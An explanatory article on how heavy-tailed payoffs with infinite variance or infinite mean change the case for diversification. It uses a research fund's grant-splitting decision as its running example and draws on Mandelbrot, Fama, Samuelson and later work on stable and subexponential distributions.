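# Diversification when returns have infinite variance or infinite mean

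## Heavy-tailed payoffs and the decision to split a budget

Diversification means spreading money over several investments so that the total does not depend on any one of them. Economists usually date the theory to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on portfolios, and banks and insurers have since treated diversification as the standard way to reduce risk. It does reduce risk in most settings, but the exceptions involve payoffs with very heavy tails, where a few outcomes are so much larger than the rest that the best-fitting statistical model has an infinite variance or even an infinite mean. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) cites a 1965 result by the economist Eugene Fama as an early case in which diversification had adverse effects. Mathematicians have since proved that, for many payoffs with infinite mean, a more even split makes a large total more likely.

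When spreading a budget makes a large total more likely, it hurts an insurer, who has to pay that total, and helps a funder of research, who wants it to be large. Most of the literature comes from insurance and finance and concerns losses, but Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, point out that the preference reverses for gains and give research and development as their example. The advice not to diversify, taken from catastrophe insurance, is therefore backwards for grantmaking.

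### A fund with 100 proposals

Suppose a fund has $10 million and up to 100 proposals. The proposals are comparable, in the sense that nothing in the files lets the staff rank them. Project i returns X_i dollars' worth of value for each dollar it receives, where X_i is random, independent of the other projects, and has the same distribution for all of them. Value is also proportional to money, so a grant twice as large returns twice as much. If project i receives a share w_i of the budget (its weight), the fund's total is

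$10 million × (w_1·X_1 + w_2·X_2 + … + w_n·X_n), with the weights adding up to 1.

The fund could put $10 million into one project, $1 million into each of ten, or $100,000 into each of a hundred. To isolate the effect of the tail on the decision to split, this example leaves out the minimum useful size of real projects, their diminishing returns, and the ability of good staff to tell some proposals apart.

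### The ordinary case

Let X have a mean μ and a finite standard deviation σ. The weights add up to 1, so the expected total is $10 million × μ however the budget is split, and the split changes only the spread around it. Because the projects are independent, their variances add, and a project with weight w contributes w²σ² to the variance per dollar. With n equal weights of 1/n, that variance is n × σ²/n² = σ²/n, and the standard deviation is σ divided by the square root of n. Equal weights give the lowest variance of any weighting of the n projects.

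If μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.87, the fund expects $15 million from any split. The standard deviation is $8.7 million with one project, $2.7 million with ten and $0.87 million with a hundred. Going from one project to ten removes about two thirds of the original standard deviation, and going from ten to a hundred removes only about another fifth.

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews the standard result, which goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1967. When independent, identically distributed gains have a finite mean, a risk-averse decision maker who maximises expected utility divides the budget evenly, and a risk-seeking one puts everything on a single project. In that case, whether the fund should want less spread depends on its attitude to risk.

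### The Pareto distribution and the tail exponent

Some quantities cluster around a typical size and others do not. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, contrasts human heights, where the tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, with American towns, where the largest has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest. City sizes roughly follow a power law, and the simplest power law is the Pareto distribution. With the smallest possible payoff set at 1, it is

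P(X > x) = x^(−α), for x above 1.

The tail exponent is α. Doubling the threshold x multiplies the chance of exceeding it by 2^(−α), which is a quarter at α = 2, a half at α = 1 and about 0.71 at α = 0.5. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail.

One project in a hundred pays more than x = 100^(1/α), the solution of x^(−α) = 1/100. The same calculation gives the other levels below.

| Tail exponent α | Half of projects exceed | One in 10 exceeds | One in 100 exceeds | One in 1,000 exceeds | Mean | Variance |
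|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 2 | infinite |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | infinite | infinite |

The row for α = 3 is the ordinary case from above, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Suppose the fund makes a hundred grants of $100,000. On average, one of them will return more than $1 million at α = 2, $10 million at α = 1 and $1 billion at α = 0.5. The median moves only from 1.3 to 4 across the rows, so a funder learns very little about α from what a typical grant achieves.

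As Newman notes, few real quantities follow a Pareto distribution over their whole range, and a pure power law usually appears only above some minimum size. Chen and Wang use a general definition that requires only that P(X > x) behave like x^(−α) for large x, up to a slowly varying factor.

### Where the mean and the variance go

The mean of a Pareto payoff is the sum of each possible size multiplied by its probability, which can be added up in tenfold bands. At α = 2, payoffs between 1 and 10 contribute 1.8 to the mean, payoffs between 10 and 100 contribute 0.18, and each later band contributes a tenth as much as the one before, so the sum converges to 2. At α = 1, every band contributes the same 2.3, so the sum grows without limit. At α = 0.5, each band contributes about three times as much as the one before. The variance depends on the squares of the payoffs, so it becomes infinite at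 a higher α than the mean does. At α = 2, every band already adds the same amount to the mean square. In general, the mean of X^k, where X is the payoff, is infinite exactly when α is k or less, so the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less.

When payoffs have an infinite mean, averages of real data do not settle down. The law of large numbers makes the average of n independent payoffs converge to the mean as n grows, provided the mean is finite. Chen and Wang note that if the payoffs are positive and their mean is infinite, the average grows without bound. The largest payoff among n projects is typically about the size that one project in n exceeds, which is n^(1/α) for tail index α. That project's contribution to the average is this amount divided by n. At α = 2 the contribution is about 0.1 for a hundred projects and 0.01 for ten thousand,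 so the best project matters less and less. At α = 1 it stays near 1 however many projects there are. At α = 0.5 it is about 100 for a hundred projects and 10,000 for ten thousand, so new best projects keep pulling the average up as the record gets longer.

Newman notes that any finite set of measurements has a finite mean, even when the underlying distribution has an infinite mean. But if someone repeats the set of measurements many times, its mean will usually be modest and occasionally be enormous, so it is a poor guide to the next repetition. If the fund's payoffs have α below 1, the fund can learn little from the average return on its last hundred grants about the average on the next hundred.

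### Comparisons that still work

When the mean is infinite, expected value cannot rank different ways of splitting a budget, because it is infinite for each of them. The same problem arises in the St. Petersburg game. Two other tools can still compare the splits.

One measure is the quantile, the level that a payoff stays at or below with probability p. For the Pareto distribution it is (1 − p)^(−1/α), so the 99% quantile at α = 1 is 100, the level in the table that one project in a hundred exceeds. When the payoff is a loss, banks and insurers call the quantile Value-at-Risk. A 99% Value-at-Risk of $100 million means the loss stays within $100 million with probability 99%. A quantile is finite for every distribution. Regulators also use expected shortfall, which averages the Value-at-Risk over all worse cases and can be infinite when the mean is.

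The other tool, first-order stochastic dominance, compares two payoffs at every threshold. A payoff Y dominates a payoff X if, for every level x, Y is at least as likely as X to exceed x. Equivalently, every quantile of Y is at least as large as the same quantile of X. Among the Pareto payoffs in the table, each row dominates the rows above it, because x^(−α) rises as α falls. Everyone who prefers more to less will choose Y if the payoffs are gains and X if they are losses, whatever their attitude to risk.

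First-order stochastic dominance cannot rank different splits of the fund's budget when the mean payoff is finite. All splits then have the same mean, and Chen and Wang point out that one of two payoffs with the same finite mean can dominate the other only if their distributions are identical. Some splits are more spread out than others, but none has a higher chance of exceeding a threshold for every choice of threshold. One split can strictly dominate another only when the mean is infinite.

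### Two conventions for the exponent

Published exponents come in two forms that differ by 1. The tail exponent α describes the chance of exceeding x, P(X > x). Many papers in physics and network science instead report the density exponent, which describes the probability density at x. The density is the rate at which P(X > x) falls as x grows. For a Pareto payoff, that rate is α·x^(−α−1), so the density exponent is α + 1.

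Newman reports density exponents, which are one higher than tail exponents. His fitted exponent of 1.80 for the intensity of wars between 1816 and 1980 is therefore a tail exponent of 0.80. A reader who mistakes 1.80 for the tail exponent will conclude that war intensity has a finite mean and an infinite variance, but the fitted model has an infinite mean. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) derives the density exponent at which 20% of a population holds exactly 80% of a resource, and gets about 2.16, a tail exponent of 1.16. So a funder who assumes that a fifth of projects will produce four fifths of the value is also assuming infinite variance if the payoffs are Pareto.

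Insurance papers often report a shape parameter ξ instead of α. When ξ is positive, it equals 1/α, and the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

### The objection that everything is finite

No project can return infinite value, and the amount of money in the world is finite. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) makes a weaker claim, that some quantities may really have an infinite mean while others must have a finite one for physical reasons. If every payoff has a ceiling, every payoff has a finite mean and variance, and it can seem that no other case arises.

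The economist Vilfredo Pareto proposed his law for personal incomes in 1896 with an exponent of about 1.7, which implies infinite variance. Mandelbrot (2003), in *Heavy tails in finance for independent or multifractal price increments*, recalls that this was the strongest conventional argument against the law. Pareto offered a modified formula with an extra factor that thins the far tail. In 1953 Herbert Simon called infinite moments "improper". Mandelbrot answers that they are "perfectly proper" and have important consequences.

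In *The variation of certain speculative prices* (1963), Mandelbrot plotted the average squared daily change in the price of cotton, adding one day at a time from 1900 onwards. The curve should level off if the variance is finite, but it kept jumping, even though the sample was enormous by the standards of economics. Mandelbrot proposed to explain the jumps by assuming that the underlying variance was infinite. A tail exponent of about 1.7 fitted the cotton prices well. Fama concluded that if the variance is infinite, the sample variance is probably meaningless as a measure of spread.

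Chen and Wang make a similar case for infinite means. Observed averages are always finite, so a finite average is not evidence against the model. The model's suitability depends on whether averages stabilise within the observed range. A modeller can always impose a cap or a thinner tail, but Chen and Wang warn that the results may then depend on the correction chosen or even be misleading.

If the fund's payoffs have α = 0.5 and are capped at a million per dollar, their mean is finite, at 1,999. Raising the cap to a hundred million raises the mean to 19,999. Among 100 projects, the chance that at least one reaches the lower cap is under 10%, and the chance for the higher cap is about 1%, so the fund's record will hardly ever show which cap is right. Half the time, the average payoff across the 100 projects will be below about 350. The mean is finite, but it mostly reflects a guess about the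 cap. At α = 1, the same change of cap moves the mean only from about 15 to about 19, so the objection has much more force near α = 1 than well below it.

Infinite means can also arise from simple calculations. Chen and Wang give the example of the reciprocal of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which has the Pareto distribution with α = 1. Value per dollar is also a ratio, so it may well behave this way if its denominator can come close to zero.

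The evidence that real data call for infinite-mean models is mixed. Changes in financial prices typically have a finite mean and, in most modern estimates, a finite variance. Chen and Wang's survey of catastrophes includes tail exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. For operational losses at banks, such as fraud and system failures, they report a study in which six of eight business lines had estimates below 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two. An estimate slightly below 1 is weak evidence that the mean is infinite.

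The objection does affect theorems about splitting, because a ceiling on payoffs, however high, makes the mean finite. An even split can then no longer be more likely than a single project to exceed x for every level x, though it may still be more likely to do so for every level a funder cares about.

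## Measuring portfolio risk when the variance is infinite

The rule that an equal split among n projects divides the standard deviation by √n does not apply when the variance is infinite, because the standard deviation is then infinite however the fund splits the money. The split still affects how widely the total varies, so the theory needs another measure of spread. Mandelbrot's 1963 work on cotton prices used a family of distributions that have such a measure, and by 1967 Fama and Samuelson had used it to rework the theory of portfolio choice.

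Mandelbrot started from Louis Bachelier's 1900 model, in which successive price changes are independent and normally distributed. If daily changes are normal, weekly and monthly changes are normal too, but more spread out. Real prices had far too many outliers to fit this model. Some economists traced the large changes to particular causes and deleted them. Mandelbrot objected that there is often no visible gap between the outliers and the rest, so nobody can say where to stop deleting. Others mixed in a second normal distribution with a large variance, but explaining the erratic sample variance took more and more such components. *The variation of certain speculative prices* drops the normal distribution but keeps the convenient property that daily, weekly and monthly changes have the same type of distribution.

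### Stable distributions

A distribution is stable if independent copies of it add up to the same shape, rescaled and shifted. Mandelbrot (2001) traces the idea to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1853, and Paul Lévy worked out the whole family in the 1920s. Four numbers identify each member:

- The exponent α runs from just above 0 up to 2. At 2 the distribution is normal. Below 2 it has power-law tails with tail exponent α, so this is the same α as in the Pareto distribution.
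- The skewness β runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the distribution is symmetric, and at 1 the whole power-law tail lies on the upper side.
- The location δ is the mean when α is above 1. In a symmetric distribution it is also the median.
- The scale c is the width. Doubling a payoff doubles its scale. For a normal distribution, c is the standard deviation divided by √2.

The variance is finite only at α = 2. Mandelbrot hypothesized that α lies between 1 and 2 for speculative prices, which gives them a mean but no finite variance. Fama (1963), in *Mandelbrot and the Stable Paretian Hypothesis*, pointed out that variability can still be described in other ways, such as by the range that holds the middle half of the outcomes. Within a stable family with fixed α and β, every such range is proportional to c. He thought the worst practical problem was that explicit formulas for the density exist in only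 three cases: the normal, the symmetric case with α = 1 (the Cauchy distribution), and the fully skewed case with α = 0.5.

The property that matters for portfolios is how scales combine. When independent stable payoffs share the same α, their scales raised to the power α add up:

c_total^α = c_1^α + c_2^α + … + c_n^α.

At α = 2 the squares add, which is the familiar rule for variances. At α = 1 the scales themselves add, and at α = 0.5 their square roots add. Two payoffs of scale 1 therefore have a sum of scale 1.41 at α = 2, 2 at α = 1 and 4 at α = 0.5. (Fama and Mandelbrot write γ for c^α, while some later authors write γ for c itself.)

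Mandelbrot checked the rule on cotton prices. If daily changes are independent and stable, c^α for a monthly change should equal the daily c^α times the number of trading days in a month. He first compared daily prices from around 1950 with monthly prices from 1880 to 1940. The ratios were absurdly large, which he attributed to government price supports that had made later prices less volatile. With daily prices from around 1900, the ratio was 18, somewhat below the actual number of trading days. He was satisfied with that, though he admitted he had chosen the period haphazardly rather than strictly at random.

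### The width of an equal split

Suppose the fund gives a share w_i of its budget to project i, and the payoffs per dollar are independent and stable with the same α. Multiplying a payoff by w_i multiplies its scale by w_i, so for the total per dollar

c_total^α = w_1^α·c_1^α + … + w_n^α·c_n^α.

Let every project have scale c and every weight be 1/n. The right-hand side is then n × (1/n)^α × c^α, or n^(1−α)·c^α. Taking the power 1/α of both sides gives

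c_total = c × n^(1/α − 1).

At α = 2 the exponent is −1/2, which gives the ordinary square-root rule. The exponent rises towards zero as α falls to 1, and it is positive when α is below 1.

| Tail exponent α | Width with 10 equal grants (one grant = 1) | Width with 100 equal grants | Grants needed to halve the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 2,048 |
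| 1 | 1 | 1 | impossible |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 | impossible |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | impossible |

Suppose the middle half of the outcomes spans $10 million when the fund puts its whole $10 million into one project. If the fund instead makes a hundred grants of $100,000, that range is $1 million wide at α = 2, $2.2 million at α = 1.5 and $6.6 million at α = 1.1. At α = 1.1, it would take 2,048 grants of under $5,000 each to halve the original $10 million range. At α = 0.8, the hundred grants widen the range to $32 million, and at α = 0.5 to $1 billion.

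Infinite variance by itself does not undermine diversification. At α = 1.5 the fund still gets most of the usual reduction in width, and the reduction shrinks seriously only as α approaches 1. Knowing only that payoffs have infinite variance tells a fund very little about how much spreading will help, since spreading could multiply the width by anything from 0.10 to 100.

Whether a narrower total is better depends on what the fund wants. For symmetric payoffs, a wider distribution is more likely to exceed any level above the median and to fall short of any level below it. Chen and Wang show that for independent symmetric stable losses, an even split gives the lowest Value-at-Risk at any level above 50% when α is above 1, and holding a single risk does so when α is 1 or less (at exactly 1, all splits tie). For gains, a threshold-seeking funder, who wants the best chance that the total exceeds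 some high level, prefers the wider distribution, and so does better with one grant at α = 1.5 and with a hundred at α = 0.8.

The fund's payoffs in the running example are Pareto, not stable, so the rule describes them well only once the fund holds many projects. When independent, identically distributed payoffs are added and the sum is suitably shifted and rescaled, its distribution can only converge to a stable one. If the payoffs have a power-law tail with α below 2, the limit is a stable distribution with the same α, just as the limit is normal for payoffs with finite variance. At α = 0.5, a hundred grants come close to the stable case: the median payoff rises nearly ninety times, from 4 to about 350, compared with a hundred times for exactly stable payoffs. When α is 1 or more, the table is a rougher guide to the effect of the first hundred grants.

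### Fama's portfolio model

Real investments are rarely independent. Shares tend to rise and fall with the market, and research projects in one field may all depend on the same premise. Fama's *Portfolio Analysis in a Stable Paretian Market* (1965) handled this by generalising a technique of William Sharpe's, in which a single common factor stands in for all the separate correlations between pairs of assets. The return on asset i is

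R_i = a_i + b_i·M + e_i,

where M is the return on the market, b_i is the asset's exposure to it, and e_i is the part specific to the asset. M and all the e_i are independent, symmetric and stable, with one shared α above 1.

For a portfolio with weights w_i, the market exposures combine into a single number, b = w_1·b_1 + … + w_n·b_n. The market's contribution to the portfolio's return is then b·M, and the specific parts add up by the rule above. The scale of the portfolio satisfies

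c_total^α = |b|^α·c_M^α + (w_1^α·c_1^α + … + w_n^α·c_n^α).

This quantity, the portfolio's dispersion, replaces the variance. The market term remains however many assets the investor holds. With equal weights and equal scales, the bracket is n^(1−α)·c^α, which goes to zero as n grows if α is above 1, stays constant if α = 1, and grows without limit if α is below 1.

Suppose the fund's projects have α = 1.5, a specific part of scale 1, and full exposure to a shared factor of scale 0.5. With equal grants, the fund's total scale is 1.22 for one project, 0.77 for ten and 0.59 for a hundred, and it stays above 0.5 however many projects the fund adds. Going from ten to a hundred projects removes less than a fifth of the one-project scale, compared with about a quarter when there is no shared factor.

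For each possible mean return, an investor then picks the weights with the lowest scale. These portfolios form the efficient set, which serves the same purpose as Markowitz's efficient set for mean and variance. Samuelson's *Efficient Portfolio Selection for Pareto-Lévy Investments* (1967) describes the same minimisation, and notes that his version with a shared component matches the Sharpe–Fama model if that component represents the business cycle.

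The efficient weights depend more strongly on differences in width as α falls. For independent projects with equal means, the weights that minimise the scale are proportional to c_i^(−α/(α−1)). If one of two projects is twice as wide as the other, the narrower one gets 80% of the money at α = 2, 89% at 1.5 and 99.95% at 1.1. Below α = 1 the formula no longer gives a minimum, and the narrowest portfolio holds only the narrowest project. Nobody knows the scales of research projects well enough to use weights like those at α = 1.1, so the formula mostly shows a funder how fragile the efficient set becomes near α = 1.

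Keeping part of the budget in cash still reduces risk at every tail index α. If the fund invests half and keeps half in cash, the scale of its return halves.

Cornelis Los (2004), in *When to Put All Your Eggs in One Basket*, complained that the standard textbooks had dropped all of this. Kevin Dowd had called it a "laughable conclusion" that putting everything in one basket might be good risk management. Los replied that the conclusion is correct when α is below 1, and this is true for an investor who fears losses.

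### Samuelson's argument for risk-averse investors

Fama's approach ranks portfolios by two numbers. In *General Proof that Diversification Pays*, Samuelson (1967) wanted to justify diversification without reducing portfolios to such summary numbers. He had taught the theorem that diversification pays for years, but could not produce a reference when a challenger asked for one.

For two projects with the same distribution, the proof compares a split of 70% to project A and 30% to project B with the reverse. The two portfolios have the same distribution, so an investor values them equally. In every outcome, an even split pays halfway between what these two portfolios pay. A risk-averse investor by definition prefers the halfway payment to a 50-50 gamble between the two payments, so the even split has the higher expected utility. The same argument works for n projects, by averaging over every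 way of assigning a given set of weights to them.

This step requires only that swapping the projects leaves their joint distribution unchanged, not that they are independent, and Samuelson proved that version as well. He also showed that, even when projects are not interchangeable, the best portfolio always includes an investment that is independent of all the others and has a mean at least as high as theirs. This can fail when investments are positively correlated. In Samuelson's example, two normal investments have the same mean, variances of 2 and 1, and a covariance of 1.1, and the best portfolio puts nothing into the one with the larger variance.

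Samuelson assumed a finite variance and noted that the assumption matters. The average of two Cauchy payoffs has the same distribution as one. For what he called the arc-sine Pareto-Lévy case, where α is 0.5, he wrote that the average has a "worse distribution". He explained that the proof fails there because expected utility cannot be finite for any risk-averse investor.

Both remarks depend on whether the long tail consists of losses or gains, which matters for grantmaking. Averaging two payoffs at α = 0.5 doubles the loss at every quantile if the tail consists of losses, but doubles the gain if it consists of gains. Expected utility can also be finite for gains with an infinite mean. With logarithmic utility, a Pareto payoff at α = 0.5 has an expected utility of 2, so the proof applies unchanged and the even split is best. Samuelson's objection holds when the heavy tail consists of losses,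 because a risk-averse investor's utility falls at least in proportion to the loss, which makes expected utility minus infinity.

Most work on heavy-tailed losses does without expected utility because, as Ibragimov and Walden explain, the framework usually assumes moments that such losses lack. In many respects, this left only Value-at-Risk and "safety-first" rules, which limit the chance of a disaster. However, when α is between 1 and 2, expected utility exists for any investor whose utility falls no faster than in proportion to large losses, and for that investor Samuelson's argument holds despite the infinite variance.

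### Where the assumptions give way

A single scale can describe a portfolio's risk only if all the payoffs have the same exponent, because payoffs with different exponents do not add up to a stable total. Los quotes Edgar Peters, who wrote in 1994 that no theory existed for combining them, and cites work by J. Huston McCulloch in which the efficient frontier needs three dimensions. If half of a fund's projects have α = 1.5 and half have α = 0.8, spreading money across more projects narrows the contribution of the first group and widens that of the second. The projects with the smallest exponent account for nearly all sufficiently large totals, because the probability of a very large payoff falls more slowly with size when the exponent is smaller.

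An efficient set in mean and scale requires a finite mean, so α must be above 1. When α is 1 or less and payoffs are symmetric, the median can replace the mean, so some comparison of portfolios is still possible. For skewed payoffs with α below 1, Mandelbrot warned that the location parameter δ has "no obvious interpretation".

**Symmetry.** Fama's market returns can rise or fall by similar amounts, but most research payoffs cannot, because a grant can lose only the money spent on it while its upside has no such limit. If all the projects share the same skewness, the rule for the width still holds, but the centre of the distribution also moves. When α is between 1 and 2, the median of a right-skewed payoff lies below its mean, and spreading shrinks that gap by the factor in the table. The typical total therefore rises, although the mean does not change. At α = 1, spreading moves the whole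 distribution up. The average of a hundred Pareto payoffs has a median above 6, against 2 for one payoff. The band that holds the middle half of the outcomes also widens by more than half, because a single Pareto payoff is still far from its stable limit. When α is below 1 and the payoff is stable and starts at zero, spreading multiplies every quantile by the table's factor, which is a special case of the dominance theorems for infinite means.

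Mandelbrot and Fama fitted their exponents to changes in the logarithm of the price, while the portfolio theory applies to the returns themselves. Samuelson noted in a 1967 footnote that if the log change is stable with α between 1 and 2, the price change has no finite mean, but he set the difficulty aside "with due warning". *Portfolio Selection in a Log-Stable Market* (1975) reported that its author knew of no paper that had worked out what stable log changes imply for portfolios. Anyone who estimates a tail exponent from log-transformed grant outcomes will run into the same problem.

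### What became of the hypothesis for stock prices

Early evidence favoured Mandelbrot's model. In his dissertation, Fama used three methods to estimate α for each of the thirty stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and the estimates were consistently below 2. He still wanted tests on a broader range of prices before anyone accepted the model.

In the late 1990s physicists began working with records of individual trades, and their results went against Mandelbrot's proposal that returns follow a stable distribution with infinite variance. Gopikrishnan, Meyer and Amaral, in *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, analysed every trade on the three main American stock markets over two years and found tail exponents of 3.1 for gains and 2.84 for losses. A stable distribution with a power-law tail must have an exponent below 2. *Physics and Financial Economics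 (1776-2014)* (2014) concludes that this literature confirmed the variance to be finite and so ruled out Mandelbrot's stable distributions.

Later surveys agree that the variance is finite but differ on the tail exponent. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) describes estimates as consistently around 3 across markets and sampling frequencies. *Financial Return Distributions* (2021) reports exponents from 2.5 to 4 depending on the stock and argues that the value 3 should not be called a law. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives a wider range, from 2 to 5, and warns that the estimates are imprecise because returns are not independent over time. *Multivariate Distributions in Non-Stationary Complex Systems II* (2024), a study of 479 stocks, describes an exponent of about 2 for moderate returns that rises to about 3 for very large ones. An analyst who fitted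 only the moderate returns could easily conclude that the variance was infinite.

The best defence of the stable model is that the usual estimators are biased. Weron showed in *Levy-stable distributions revisited* that they overstate the exponent in finite samples when the true α is close to 2, so an estimate near 3 may come from a stable distribution with α of about 1.8. Mandelbrot had noticed the same bias in 1963, when he found that a tail plot from a small sample is steeper than the true tail if α is above roughly 1.5. The objection is fair, but it makes little difference to a portfolio. At α = 1.8, the return distribution of a hundred independent holdings is 0.13 times as wide as that of one holding, compared with 0.10 times when the variance is finite.

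The stable theory therefore no longer applies to share prices, the use for which Mandelbrot, Fama and Samuelson built it. It still applies, exactly or in the limit of many holdings, to independent payoffs with a common tail exponent below 2. If losses are stable with a tail exponent of 0.85, the value Chen and Wang report for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, an insurer that swapped one such risk for equal shares in a hundred independent ones would make the distribution of its losses about 2.3 times as wide.

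## How one project comes to dominate the total

The scale describes how widely a fund's total varies, but not where the very large totals come from. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, imagines polling fifty students whose heights add up to about 300 feet and whose Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000. The height total is probably large because many of the students are a little over six feet tall. The follower total probably comes mostly from one celebrity with about a million followers. Nair, Wierman and Zwart (2022), in *Catastrophes, Conspiracies, and Subexponential Distributions*, call the pattern in the follower counts the "catastrophe principle". Earthquake deaths follow it too. About 316,000 of the roughly 320,000 people killed by earthquakes in 2010 died in the one that struck Haiti.

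Probability theorists also speak of a single big jump. *The principle of a single big jump* describes it as a folklore fact that when a random walk with heavy-tailed steps reaches a very high point, one very large step is essentially responsible.

### Subexponential payoffs

The class of payoffs that behave this way has an exact definition, which Chistyakov introduced in 1964. A positive payoff X is subexponential if, for n independent copies of it,

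P(X_1 + … + X_n > x) ≈ n × P(X > x),

where the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as x grows. Goldie and Klüppelberg, in *Subexponential Distributions*, note that if this holds for two copies, it holds for any number.

The right-hand side is also roughly the chance that the largest payoff exceeds x. If each payoff exceeds x with a small probability p, at least one of n does with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to n·p. So the total exceeds a very high x about as often as the largest payoff does. The payoffs are positive, so the total exceeds x whenever the largest payoff does. A total above x therefore almost always includes a single payoff above x.

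Every power law is subexponential, and so is the lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean and variance. A funder who finds that one grant explains an exceptional year therefore can't conclude that the variance is infinite. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) shows that one variable can dominate a large sum even when the distribution isn't heavy-tailed.

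### One huge payoff or several large ones

Goldie and Klüppelberg prove the rule for power laws by considering two cases in which the total payoff of two projects exceeds x. Either both payoffs exceed x/2, or one is at most x/2 and the other makes up the rest.

Suppose two independent projects have Pareto payoffs with α = 1 and a minimum of 1. Their total exceeds 1,000 if both pay more than 500, which has a probability of 1/500 squared, or 4 in a million. It also exceeds 1,000 if either project alone pays more than 1,000, which has a probability of about 2 in a thousand, 500 times as high. For a total above 10,000, a single large payoff is 5,000 times as likely as two payoffs above 5,000. Two large payoffs require two rare events, and under a power law a payoff half as large is only modestly more likely.

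In the remaining case, one payoff falls slightly short of x and the other makes up the difference. This adds little to the probability that the total exceeds x, because the second payoff is usually small and a payoff is only 1% more likely to exceed 990 than to exceed 1,000.

With normal payoffs, by contrast, a large total usually comes from two moderately good projects. Suppose two independent payoffs are measured in standard deviations from the mean, and consider a total above 6. The chance that either payoff exceeds 6 is about 2 in a billion, while the chance that both exceed 3 is about 1.8 in a million. Exponential payoffs are the boundary case, since every division of a given total between two of them is equally likely.

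Goldie and Klüppelberg describe how an insurer's path to bankruptcy depends on the distribution of its claims. If the claims are light-tailed, they run above their usual level for a period before bankruptcy, so the reserves drain visibly. If they are subexponential, business looks normal until one claim exhausts the reserves. Similarly, a run of ordinary years at a fund gives no sign of whether a huge payoff is coming.

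### Adding the weights

The same reasoning gives the chance of a large total for any split of a budget. If project i has weight w_i, it lifts the total per dollar above x on its own when w_i·X_i > x, that is, when X_i > x/w_i. For a power law with tail exponent α, dividing the threshold by w_i multiplies the probability by w_i^α. Since one project is almost always responsible, the chances add up:

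P(total > x) ≈ P(X > x) × (w_1^α + w_2^α + … + w_n^α).

Goldie and Klüppelberg give a more general form of this formula, which they credit to Davis and Resnick. With equal weights, the sum is n × (1/n)^α, or n^(1−α). This is the width factor for stable payoffs, n^(1/α − 1), raised to the power α.

| Tail exponent α | Chance of a very large total, 10 equal grants (one grant = 1) | 100 equal grants |
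|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Splitting the money across ten grants instead of one gives the fund ten chances at a huge payoff, but each grant is a tenth of the size, so its payoff per dollar has to be ten times as large to have the same effect. Ten chances more than make up for this at α = 0.7, where a payoff ten times as large is about one-fifth as likely, but not at α = 1.5, where it is about 1/32 as likely.

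Suppose the fund wants its $10 million to return more than $10 billion. At α = 0.7, splitting a single $10 million grant into ten grants of $1 million raises the probability from about 0.8% to about 1.6%. At α = 1.5, the same split lowers it from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 100,000.

Unequal splits usually fall in between. If half the money goes to one project and nine others share the rest equally, the factor is 1.8 at α = 0.7 and 0.47 at α = 1.5. If projects have the same exponent but differ in how often they produce large payoffs, each term in the sum is multiplied by that project's tail coefficient, the constant A in P(X > x) ≈ A·x^(−α).

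### How fast spreading reduces large losses

Hyung and de Vries (2005), in *Portfolio Diversification Effects of Downside Risk*, applied the equal-split formula to share portfolios. Splitting a portfolio equally among k independent shares whose losses follow power laws with the same α multiplies the chance of losing more than a fixed large amount by k^(1−α). It multiplies the Value-at-Risk, the loss exceeded with a fixed probability, by the width factor, k^(1/α − 1).

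With α = 3, roughly the value for shares, ten holdings cut Value-at-Risk to 0.22 of its level for one holding. With normal returns, the square-root rule gives 0.32. Value-at-Risk therefore falls faster when returns have heavy tails but finite variance than when they are normal. Under a power law, the danger is a single very large loss, and splitting the money ten ways makes that loss ten times smaller while only making it ten times as likely that some share has one.

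The ranking reverses if the manager fixes the size of the loss and tracks its probability. Normal tails shrink exponentially, so for a large enough portfolio the probability of a disastrous loss falls much more steeply under the normal model than under a power law.

Hyung and de Vries tested this on 15 shares picked arbitrarily from the S&P 100, using 5,526 daily returns from 1980 to 2001. They used a market model like Fama's, with the S&P 500 as the common factor, and estimated a common tail exponent of about 3.2. The shares' own movements contributed almost nothing to extreme losses once the portfolio held about seven shares. It took about twice as many shares to remove their contribution to the variance.

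The total risk fell far less. One share lost more than a certain amount on 5.0% of days, a portfolio of five on 1.2%, one of ten on 0.63% and one of fifteen on 0.58%. If the shares had been independent, the formula would give about 0.03% for ten, although a loss that occurs on one day in twenty isn't extreme enough for the formula to be precise. Most of the gap comes from influences the shares have in common. The market explained part of it, and a second common influence, which Hyung and de Vries couldn't identify, explained more of the extreme losses than the market did, although it had hardly shown up in the variance.

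The figure of seven shares depends on an exponent α of about 3, so it doesn't apply to research grants. At α = 1.5, it takes a hundred independent projects to cut the chance of a very large total tenfold.

### The largest payoff's share of a track record

Everything so far concerns exceptional totals. When α is below 1, the largest payoff also accounts for much of an ordinary total. Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, collects the main results:

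- When the mean is finite, the largest payoff's share of the total shrinks to zero as the record grows. O'Brien proved in 1980 that this happens only when the mean is finite.
- When α is between 0 and 1, the share stays random however long the record gets. Bingham and Teugels showed in 1981 that the total then averages 1/(1 − α) times the largest payoff.
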